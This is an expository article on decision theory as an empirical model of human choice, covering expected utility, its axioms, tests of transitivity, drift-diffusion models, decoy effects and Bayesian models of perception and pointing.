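# Decision theory as an empirical model of human choice

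## What a decision-theoretic model says about people

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and statisticians work on it, and most start from the same model, expected utility. A person in this model assigns a number to each possible outcome, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954.

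A decision-theoretic model can be used to make descriptive claims about how people choose or normative claims about how they ought to choose. Someone who chooses against the model is a counterexample to the descriptive claim, but a defender of the normative claim can reply that the person has made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility still has wide support as a standard of good choice, but researchers no longer generally accept it as an adequate description of actual choices. How badly it describes them, and where, depends a good deal on the part of the model being considered.

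### A choice in numbers

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the question of whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She can go or stay at home. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and she puts the chance that it is at 50%. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200 for her, a year on a storm-damaged one has 20, and staying at home has 100 either way. Utility here is a number standing for how much she prefers an outcome. The expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, so she should go. In general, for an option $A$ whose possible outcomes $x_i$ have probabilities $p_i$,

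$$EU(A) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The verdict depends on the inputs. If the chance of a sound boat drops below four in nine, about 44%, staying at home wins.

Bernoulli noticed that people often turn down the gamble with the higher average payout, and he explained this by supposing that each extra coin adds less utility for someone who already has many. Johnson and Busemeyer (2010), in *Decision making under risk and uncertainty*, write this as a power function, $u(x) = x^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 dollars has a utility of 10, and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain. A person with this utility function would take a certain 30 dollars over the gamble, even though the gamble pays 50 on average.

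Someone deciding whether to take a boat has no published odds to go on, unlike a gambler in a casino. Subjective expected utility theory uses the person's own degrees of belief instead. Two people with identical desires can then choose differently because one is more confident that the boat is safe, and both count as maximising expected utility.

Before anyone can derive a prediction from the model, they have to fill in seven things:

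- the options;
- the states of the world, meaning the facts outside the person's control that affect how things turn out;
- the outcome of each option in each state;
- a probability for each state;
- a utility for each outcome;
- a rule for combining these (multiply and add);
- a rule for choosing (take the highest total).

The theory fixes the last two, though researchers who fit it to data usually have to make the rule for choosing probabilistic, since people often choose differently when they face the same problem again. The theory doesn't supply the other five, and even writing down the outcomes is harder than it looks. Thoma calls her own table "hopelessly underspecified" because she also cares whether she will have enough money for the year, and exactly how much. She cites the philosopher James Joyce's rule that the description of an outcome is incomplete as long as some further circumstance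 would change how much the person wants it. Applied strictly, the rule makes the table for any real decision enormous, so people work with simplified versions that Savage called small worlds.

### Axioms and representation theorems

Researchers cannot observe utilities directly, so they infer them from people's choices using axioms, which are general conditions on preferences.

**Completeness** means that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Thoma's counterexample is someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming. The question has never come up for her, so she hasn't judged the two equally good either. Whether she violates the axiom depends on what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferring is just choosing,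 completeness holds automatically, because a person faced with two options ends up with one of them. If a preference is a judgement, the axiom can fail. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought completeness "very dubious" as an idealisation.

**Transitivity** means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. The usual defence is the money pump argument. Someone who has A, but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with A again and less money. This argument concerns how people ought to choose and is no evidence that their preferences are in fact transitive.

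**Independence** means that a part common to two gambles should not affect which one is preferred. If a person likes A at least as much as B, then for any C and any probability $p$,

$$pA + (1-p)C \;\succeq\; pB + (1-p)C,$$

where the left side is a gamble giving A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. Someone who would rather go to Cardiff than Bangkok should also rather have "Cardiff on heads" than "Bangkok on heads", whatever tails brings, provided tails brings the same in both cases. This sounds harmless, but it is the axiom that the economist Maurice Allais attacked in 1953 with a pair of choices that many people make and that break it.

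Von Neumann and Morgenstern added a technical condition called continuity. It requires that if someone ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This also sounds harmless, but it implies that a person would accept some tiny risk of death for 10 dollars. Many people say they never would, yet they take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar bill.

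Their representation theorem states that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy these four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the person always ranks gambles by expected utility. If a person ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, we can find the utility of Bangkok by setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offering a gamble between those two and adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, and setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4. So it makes sense to compare the gaps between outcomes for one person, but not to call one outcome "twice as good" as another or to compare one person's numbers with someone else's.

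Savage's theorem also recovers the probabilities. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fix exactly one probability function, along with a utility function. But these preferences must cover a vast set of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that brings great happiness in every state of the world, even the state in which the apocalypse comes tomorrow. An experimenter could collect only a small fraction of these preferences.

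Representation theorems show that preferences obeying the axioms can be described by some probability and utility functions. They do not show that the person has those functions in their head, or that no other description would do. For example, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility also ranks them by the cube of expected utility, which is not a weighted average of utilities, so their choices cannot show which quantity they use. For reasons like this, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems cannot serve as the foundation of decision theory.

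### Summaries of choices, or causes of them

A decision-theoretic model can be read as a description of people in two ways. On the "as if" reading, utilities and probabilities are only a compact summary of someone's choices. On the psychological reading, people really have degrees of belief and strengths of desire that correspond to those probabilities and utilities, and these cause their choices, though not necessarily through conscious calculation.

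The "as if" reading needs only evidence about choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this a principle for their whole field, holding that only choices count as evidence and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject this, using an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the small one when the large apple is gone. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may have elaborate preferences about apples eaten in company. Both accounts fit the two choices but differ about what is going on in the guest's mind, and a researcher could investigate the difference by asking the guest or setting up new situations. Physicists infer electrons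 from their traces in much the same way, and Dietrich and List see no reason to treat beliefs and preferences differently.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the "as if" reading because it covers more cases. A summary of consistent choices can include those made from habit, on impulse or after long deliberation, and researchers have applied it fruitfully to rats and pigeons. She also argues that the psychological reading attributes implausibly detailed attitudes to people. A person may well want coffee, but it is less clear that they have a standing preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when they are not running late, with enough left over for the flatmate. This seems right about a lot of everyday choice. But a bare summary gives little reason to expect the pattern to hold once circumstances change, which is a serious weakness in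 a descriptive theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, favours the psychological reading for descriptive work but holds that normative work needs the "as if" reading.

Accurate prediction does little to support the psychological reading. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* reviews two decades of studies of expert judges, such as radiologists sorting ulcers into benign and malignant. A simple weighted sum of the cues reproduced the experts' judgements very well, although the experts described much more complicated reasoning. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then showed that, under very general conditions, weighting each cue plus or minus one did as well as using weights estimated from the data. Expected utility is itself a weighted sum, so it will predict the choices of almost anyone who likes more of the good things and less of the bad, however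 they actually decide. To support the psychological reading, a researcher needs a separate measure of what people believe and want, such as their own reports, that agrees with the numbers inferred from their choices.

### Three ways to test the model

One advantage of testing the model by looking for violations of an axiom is that researchers can do it without knowing anyone's utilities. If a person's settled preferences violate independence, no utility function can represent that person as an expected-utility maximiser. But the result depends on how the options are described. Sen's guest looks inconsistent if the outcome is "a medium apple" but consistent if it is "the largest apple on the plate". Circular preferences among A, B and C can be made consistent in the same way, by treating "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes. If researchers always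 allow this, the axioms rule nothing out. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other, but this brings a normative judgement into a test meant to be descriptive.

Researchers can also measure how well the model predicts new choices. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* warns that a researcher who tries enough probabilities and utilities can always find a set that reproduces past choices, and that such a set tends to do worse on new ones. The remedy is to estimate the probabilities and utilities from one batch of choices and test the model on another, preferably against a crude alternative such as the plus-or-minus-one count. This test shows how large the model's errors are, which a list of axiom violations does not.

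The remaining test compares what a person earns with the best attainable. It works where payoffs come in money or points and the researcher knows the true odds. But it measures how good decisions are, not whether the model describes them. Suppose Thoma's boat really has only a 30% chance of being seaworthy. Going is then worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74, well short of the 100 for staying at home. If she still believes the chance is 50%, she will go, and the model will have described her correctly even though she makes the worse choice. Her neighbour, who has never left town and never considers it, stays at home and gets the better result without weighing anything. So whether people achieve the best result does not settle whether subjective expected utility describes them. Very poor results do raise a doubt, as the same review points out, because people who notice that they are very bad at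 a method may have stopped using it. Its example is a taxpayer who keeps getting into trouble by itemising deductions and may switch to something simpler.

### Well-defined and open-ended problems

All three tests require that someone has already specified the problem. A problem is well defined if its options, possible outcomes and goal are all given at the start. For example, an experimenter puts a chocolate bar and a packet of crisps on a table and asks a hungry volunteer to take the one they would rather eat. There are two options, and the outcome of each is obvious and nearly certain. The experimenter has supplied every input on the list except the volunteer's utilities, and can estimate those fairly well by asking the volunteer to rate each snack beforehand.

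In an open-ended problem, the person must work out some of the options, outcomes or goals. For example, a forty-year-old nurse who wonders whether to change career could retrain as a teacher, move into management, cut her hours, or wait to see whether the new ward manager is any better, and she may not have thought of the option she would like best. She does not know what a year of teaching would be like. She may not be sure whether she wants more money, less exhaustion, or just different colleagues. An experimenter can supply very little of this. If the experimenter gave her a list of four careers with salaries and odds of success, she would be answering a well-defined problem instead of her own.

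Johnson and Busemeyer note that most theories of decision making treat questions like whether to take a job or keep looking as choices between lists of payoffs with probabilities attached. Sometimes that is a fair approximation, as for a nurse with two written offers, whose choice is similar to that of the volunteer with the snacks. How well-defined a problem is varies by degree and has little to do with the stakes. Deciding what to cook from the odds and ends in the fridge is not well-defined, even though far less is at stake than in a well-defined bet of someone's life savings on a coin toss. Even the boat problem became well-defined only after Thoma had decided that the alternative was staying at home and that the main thing to worry about was the hull.

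## Choosing between familiar goods

A hungry volunteer choosing between a chocolate bar and a packet of crisps has about the easiest problem the model can describe. No probabilities are involved, so maximising expected utility just means taking the snack with the higher utility. If her ranking of snacks is stable, she should pick the same one every time. But if an experimenter offers her the same pair twenty times, mixed in among other pairs, she may well take the chocolate fourteen times and the crisps six.

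### One ranking plus noise

The usual repair is to keep the ranking and treat this variation as choice noise. On each occasion a random error shifts the difference between the two utilities, and the person takes whichever option comes out ahead. If the errors follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, the result is the logit choice rule:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k\,(u(A)-u(B))\big)}$$

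The number $k$ measures how closely choices follow the utilities. For $k = 1$, a utility gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For $k = 0$, the chance is 50% whatever the gap. A gap of 1 with $k = 3$ also gives 95%, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has a strong preference and noisier choices or a weak preference and less noisy ones.

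The rule makes a testable prediction because gaps add up. If the volunteer takes chocolate over crisps 73% of the time, and crisps over an apple 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between chocolate and the apple must then be 2, so the rule predicts that she will take the chocolate 88% of the time. The weaker claim that people choose more consistently when the options are further apart is very well supported. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, trace the evidence back to 1893 for perception and 1951 for economic choices.

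### Testing consistency with budgets

Economists can test whether someone has a ranking at all by assuming only that the person prefers more to less. Suppose a shopper spends 12 euros a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 1 euro and oranges 2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 oranges. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 apples and 2 oranges. Each basket would have cost only 9 euros in the other week, so both times she passed over a basket she could have bought with 3 euros to spare. If she prefers more to less, no single utility function fits both purchases.

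The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out loops like this one and longer ones through many baskets. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if the shopper could have been maximising some utility function that increases in every good. He also devised a consistency score, the fraction to which all the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The fruit shopper scores 9/12, or 0.75, and a consistent shopper scores 1.

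In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran this test on 1,182 adults from an online panel built to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, at a different exchange rate each time, and a random draw with equal odds decided which account paid out. The task involved risk, but someone who violates independence can still pass the test, because it requires only a consistent ranking of the allocations. The average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% to make the choices consistent. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 on a harder version with 50 rounds.

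These scores are high, but they do not guarantee sensible choices. A person who puts every point into the first account every time is perfectly consistent, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay and the first is often the worse bargain. To catch this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the two accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. They also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. They took this as a sign that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions.

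Supermarket data make that harder to believe. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar 22-round task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Consistency in the experiment did not correlate with consistency in shopping. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores on tasks involving risk, sharing with others and food did correlate moderately, so the score is not pure noise. The shopping result may be partly due to measuring 24 months of purchases against one unchanging utility function. Chen and colleagues found that season, time of day and discounts all affected consistency in the shop, and someone who buys more meat before a family holiday can look inconsistent on this measure without having made a mistake.

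### Preferences that seem to go in circles

A more direct challenge to a single ranking came from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky set out to build options that would make people violate transitivity, and used five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
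| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's prize as a number but its chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences in chance and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between gambles a and e and take the better chance. The same kind of rule could give circular preferences to an employer who hires the more experienced of two applicants when their intelligence test scores are within three points, and the more intelligent one otherwise.

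Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and gave them every pair 20 times over five weeks. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles of this kind in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these statistically significant. One participant explained that he chose by the size of the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

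Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue against Tversky that majority cycles in a person's choices do not show that the person's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a student who meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the library (B) and the coffee shop (C). The advisor picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her rankings by distance are ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Each day's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when her choices are combined across days.

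A person who always has some transitive ranking, but not always the same one, still has to satisfy a constraint:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1.$$

The advisor just meets the constraint, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second advisor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% breaks it, with a total of 1.1, even though the majority choices are transitive. Tversky's first participant also breaks it, with a total going through c of 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of that size can easily arise by chance, and when Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight participants, they found a significant violation in just one. They then tested 18 unscreened students on an updated version of the gambles, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student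 violated the constraint significantly with cash, and none did with the other prizes.

This preserves transitivity only as the weaker claim that people have some ranking at any given moment. The advisor has no single stable ranking of meeting places, and the logit rule predicts her choices badly. If someone picks A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, the rule predicts that they will pick A over C 80% of the time, but the advisor does so only a third of the time.

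Even the weaker claim may not hold everywhere. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to test it, since people take longer over close calls. They count someone as truly preferring A to B if the person picks A more often and, at every time limit, has made more quick choices of A than of B. This test allows for any form of noise that averages zero, but it assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices. They applied it to two older experiments with gambles much like Tversky's. Among the sets of gambles where response times settled every comparison, an average of 19% of each person's sets formed a genuine cycle in one experiment, and 14% in the other. In the second experiment each person faced each pair only 20 times, so some of these results depend on the timing of a few choices. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reach the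 same conclusion after refitting Tversky's data and four replications. A model that produces cycles fitted best for two-thirds of the participants about whom their models made predictions.

So some people probably do have intransitive preferences about gambles like these. But Tversky chose the gambles to bring this out, and says he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general. When he made the steps in probability twice as large, the number of new participants who showed the pattern in a short test fell from 13 out of 36 to 6. The case against a ranking is much weaker for someone choosing between chocolate, crisps and an apple, because that choice doesn't involve a chain of barely noticeable trade-offs.

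### How a choice unfolds

The logit rule treats noise as a brute fact. Drift-diffusion models, which psychologists first developed for memory and perception, give an account of where it comes from. In the version that Pirrone, Reina and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude-sensitivity*, describe for a choice between an apple and an orange, the process runs as follows:

1. A running total starts at zero, halfway between an upper threshold for the apple and a lower one for the orange.
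2. At each moment the person gets a noisy impression of how much better the apple is than the orange, and adds it to the total.
3. The total therefore wanders, but drifts towards the better option, faster when the difference in value is large.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the person chooses that fruit, and the time taken is the response time (plus a little for seeing the options and pressing a key).

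If the thresholds are at $+a$ and $-a$, the drift is $v$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time, the chance of reaching the upper threshold first is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av/\sigma^2)}.$$

When drift is proportional to the utility gap, this is the logit rule again, but $k$ now increases with the distance between the thresholds. Someone who sets them further apart chooses more consistently and takes longer. The average decision time is $(a/v)\tanh(av/\sigma^2)$. With $a$ and $\sigma$ both 1 and a drift of half the utility gap, a gap of 1 again gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-utility option, with an average time of 0.92 units. A gap of 3 gives 95% and 0.60 units. The same few parameters must fit both the choices and the times, so the model can fail tests that don't apply to the logit rule, which predicts only choices.

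The model does fail to predict that people choose faster when both options are good. Only the difference in value enters its total, so it predicts that choosing between two wonderful snacks takes as long as choosing between two dull ones that differ in value by the same amount. Pirrone and colleagues point out that the faster choice is often sensible, because agonising over two excellent options wastes time that could be spent enjoying either.

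One amendment to the model discounts the value of whichever snack the person is not looking at, say to 30%. With two snacks worth 5 each, the total moves towards the one in view at a rate of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and with two worth 1 each, at 0.7. The direction reverses whenever the person looks at the other snack, but the bigger swings reach a threshold sooner, so choices between higher-valued snacks are faster. The amended model also predicts that people will tend to choose what they look at longer, and they do, though they may partly be looking at what they already prefer. Gaze cannot fully explain the faster choices, since they also occur when participants have to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Colas (2017), in *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation*, fitted several models to snack choices made under that restriction.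 Models in which the two options build up separate totals that suppress each other did better than plain drift-diffusion.

### Tastier or bigger

If preferences come from a process like this, choosing the tastier of two foods should look much like judging which is bigger. In *Mental representations distinguish value-based decisions from perceptual decisions*, Smith and Krajbich (2021) compared these two kinds of decision in 42 students, using the same 100 pictures of food for both. The students first rated every picture and then made 100 choices of each of four kinds: which food they would rather eat, which picture they liked better, which food filled more of its picture, and which food weighed more.

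In all four tasks, the students followed their ratings more reliably when the ratings were further apart, and they tended to choose the option they had looked at more. When two foods had equal ratings, they chose the one they had looked at last 60–70% of the time. They chose faster when both options had high ratings in the two preference tasks, but not in the two factual tasks, which asked about size and weight. As expected, they were clearly slower in the factual tasks when the ratings were close. This effect was too weak to be significant in the preference tasks, perhaps because the ratings in those pairs were all fairly close.

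By one measure, students whose gaze mattered a lot when they chose what to eat also tended to be those whose gaze mattered when they judged weight. Like a snack's appeal, weight has to be judged from memory because it can't be seen in a picture. This is good evidence that people compare snacks in much the same way as they compare sizes. It does not show that they choose well, because only the size and weight questions have right answers.

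### Adding a third option

All these models, at least in their simple forms, have trouble predicting how choices change when another option is added. Suppose one laptop costs 500 euros and has an 8-hour battery, and another costs 700 euros and has a 12-hour battery. A shop then adds a third, which costs 750 euros and has an 11-hour battery. Hardly anyone buys it, because it is worse than the second laptop in both respects, but more people now buy the second one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this decoy effect in 1982 for products such as cars, restaurants and beer.

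Extended to three options, the logit rule makes each option's share proportional to $\exp(k\,u)$, so a new option must reduce the others' shares by the same proportion. This is too strict. If someone is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should not cut the chance of driving from a half to a third. Shifting rankings of the kind Regenwetter and colleagues allow can explain the bus case but not the decoy effect. Whenever the second laptop ranks first of three, it also ranks above the first laptop, so adding an option can never raise its share. A real decoy effect therefore counts against any account in which people arrive with rankings that the menu doesn't change. Manners can explain why Sen's dinner guest took a different apple once the largest had gone, but they don't explain the decoy effect.

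It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reproduced the effect when numbers described every feature, as with the laptops, but found that it mostly disappeared when people could see or taste one of the features. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong existing preference between the other two options. Pictures alone do not eliminate the effect, since Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues had found it in 2013 when people judged which of three rectangles was largest. Choices between gambles can also become inconsistent when the available options change. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2016), Butler and Pogrebna designed sets of lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, and found that people's choices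 from larger and smaller sets were systematically inconsistent.

Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions suggest that decoys should have little effect on choices between familiar goods. Someone comparing two laptops by price and battery life may not know how many euros an extra hour is worth to them, and a decoy gives them a reason to pick one. The volunteer who has eaten both snacks many times and much prefers chocolate is unlikely to switch to crisps because somebody has put a crushed packet of crisps next to the good one.

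## Perceiving and pointing

A judgement about which of two bars is taller can be wrong, unlike a preference between snacks. Perception researchers can therefore calculate the best performance possible with imperfect eyes and hands, and measure how close people come to it.

### A judgement as a decision

Suppose dots on a screen drift left or right and an observer has to report which. Her senses are noisy, so the same movement leaves a slightly different impression each time. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, break tasks like this into four parts:

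- the likelihood $l(s \mid x)$, which is how probable her impression $x$ would be if the true stimulus were $s$;
- the prior $\pi(s)$, which is how probable $s$ was before she looked;
- the cost function $L(s,a)$, which is what answer $a$ costs her when $s$ is true;
- the decision rule $\delta(x)$, which gives an answer for every impression.

The best rule picks the answer with the least expected loss:

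$$\delta(x) = \arg\min_a \sum_s l(s \mid x)\,\pi(s)\,L(s,a).$$

Suppose her impression on one trial has a likelihood of 0.6 if the dots are moving right and 0.4 if they are moving left, but the dots move left on three trials out of four. If every mistake loses her 1 point, this formula gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.15 for answering "left" and 0.4 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.30 for answering "right". The lower figure is better, so she should answer "left", even though her impression favors rightward motion. If missing a rightward movement loses her 3 points instead, the figure for "left" rises to 0.45 and she should answer "right".

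Researchers call this Bayesian decision theory. It is expected utility with the signs reversed, plus Bayes' rule for revising the probabilities after each impression. An ideal observer is a model that performs a task as well as its assumed noise allows. Such a model is much easier to specify than a model of someone choosing a career, because the experimenter sets the options, the payoffs and how often each stimulus appears. Only the noise is left to estimate, and researchers can measure it separately.

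### Combining sight and touch

Someone who looks at a bar while holding it gets two estimates of its height. Suppose her visual estimates scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and her estimates by touch with one of 4 mm. If the two errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, the most precise estimate is an average that weights each sense by the inverse of its variance:

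$$\hat{s} = w_V s_V + w_T s_T, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}, \qquad w_T = 1 - w_V.$$

The variances are 4 and 16, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. If the bar looks 56 mm tall and feels 51 mm tall, the best estimate is 55 mm. The combined variance is 4 × 16 / (4 + 16) = 3.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm, slightly better than the 2 mm for vision alone. A plain average would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 mm, which is worse than vision alone.

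Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people do this. Four observers judged which of two simulated bars was taller, using stereo glasses to see them and force-feedback devices on the finger and thumb to feel them. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. By touch, observers needed a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height to pick the taller one 84% of the time. By sight, they needed 4% when the picture was clear and 20% when it was at its noisiest. According to the formula, the weight on vision should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the picture gets worse.

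In the main experiment the observers used both senses, and on some trials the bar they saw was up to 6 mm taller or shorter than the one they felt, but nobody noticed the mismatch. Ernst and Banks worked out how much weight the observers gave each sense by finding which ordinary bar seemed equal in height to the mismatched one. The weights moved from sight to touch much as predicted, and with both senses the observers could detect smaller differences in height, again by about the predicted amount. Since the noise in the picture changed at random from trial to trial, the observers must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present.

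This is better evidence than a model fitted to choices after the fact, because Ernst and Banks had derived the predictions from the single-sense tasks. The observers behave as if they weighted the visual and tactile estimates by their reliability, but they may do so without calculating a variance or representing reliability separately. Ernst and Banks point out that groups of neurons tuned to different heights could produce the same result. A clear picture would give a sharp peak of activity around one height, and a noisy picture would give a broad one. Multiplying the visual and tactile activity together would put the combined peak closer to the sharper of the two.

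### Where to aim

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy turned pointing into a decision with payoffs. A person has a fraction of a second to touch a green circle that partly overlaps a red one on a screen. Touching green earns 100 points, touching red loses 100 or 500 depending on the condition, and touching the overlap brings both the gain and the loss. The movement is so hurried that the finger lands some way from where the person aimed, so the decision is where to aim. Each aim point is in effect a gamble whose odds depend on how widely the person's touches scatter.

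The table shows this calculation for someone whose touches scatter with a standard deviation of 4.05 mm in every direction. Both circles have a radius of 8.97 mm, and the centre of each lies on the edge of the other.

| Aim point, measured from the green centre away from red | Hits green | Hits red | Average points, penalty 100 | Average points, penalty 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 91% | 41% | 51 | −112 |
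| 4 mm | 81% | 12% | 69 | 21 |
| 7 mm | 59% | 3% | 56 | 44 |
| 8 mm | 50% | 2% | 48 | 42 |

The best aim point is about 4 mm from the centre with the smaller penalty and about 7 mm with the larger one. A steadier person could aim closer to the centre in both cases.

The usual measure of performance is efficiency, the points a person earns divided by the points an ideal observer with the same scatter would expect to earn. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, report that efficiencies in the original experiment ranged from 92.0% to 106.9%. A person can exceed 100% because the ideal score is an average, and a lucky person can score above it.

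Other tasks have given similar results. In *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements* (Dean, Wu and Maloney, 2007), the target lost value as time passed, and 13 of 16 people performed about as well as the ideal. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared adults' aim points with the best aim points given each person's scatter. On average the two matched closely, with a slope of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. But the best aim points accounted for only about half of the variation in the actual ones, so individuals matched their best aim points a good deal less closely than the group did on average.

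People perform worse when the best plan is less obvious. In the original task, the best aim point always lay inside the green circle, on the line through both centres. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Wu and colleagues used two penalty circles, arranged so that the best aim point was inside one of them, and people fell short of the ideal. *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements* reports that people also fell short when they had to divide a fixed amount of time between two movements.

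### Whether people know their own scatter

People can reach high efficiency without an accurate model of their own errors, as Zhang and colleagues showed. They simulated a person who wrongly believed that her touches were spread evenly over a disc instead of clustering around the aim point, and she earned 97% of the maximum. Someone who believed her variance was a quarter of its true size would earn 96%. Only a large overestimate would clearly reduce earnings, with a fourfold one lowering them to 74%.

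They therefore tested the beliefs more directly. Eighteen people practised hitting a small circle 300 times, and everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. Each person then chose between a rectangle and a circle, over many pairs, according to which would be easier to hit. They had a reason to choose well, because at the end they would try to hit some of their chosen shapes for money. Someone who knew that her touches scattered more vertically would see that a tall rectangle is easier to hit than a wide one of the same size.

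Eight of the 18 seemed simply to choose the shape with the larger area. The other ten took account of their scatter, and most had its overall size about right. But all ten underestimated how elongated it was, and eight of them treated it as round. In a second experiment with 12 new people, Zhang and colleagues doubled the practice and later let people try to hit each shape straight after choosing it. With that feedback, nobody relied on area alone, but most of those who had misjudged the shape of their scatter did not improve.

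So someone can earn nearly the maximum in the pointing task even with inaccurate beliefs about the probabilities, whereas in the boat example a mistaken belief led to the worse choice.

### Where people fall short

Rahnev and Denison collected the evidence against the view, common among researchers at the time, that human perception is close to optimal. They sorted it into eight classes:

| Task | Ideal performance | What people often do |
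|---|---|---|
| Telling two equally common stimuli apart | Favour neither answer | Favour one of them |
| Keeping the same standard across trials | Ignore previous trials | Repeat the previous answer |
| Adjusting to unequal frequencies or payoffs | Shift fully towards the commoner or better-paid answer | Shift too little |
| Trading speed against accuracy | Earn the most points per minute | Take too long |
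| Rating confidence | Be right 70% of the time when 70% sure | Be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones |
| Comparing two stimuli instead of judging one | Be more sensitive by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ | Improve by less |
| Combining cues | Weight each by its reliability | Overweight one, or do no better than with one alone |
| Other perception, including illusions | Often disputed | See a vertical line as tilted after staring at a tilted one |

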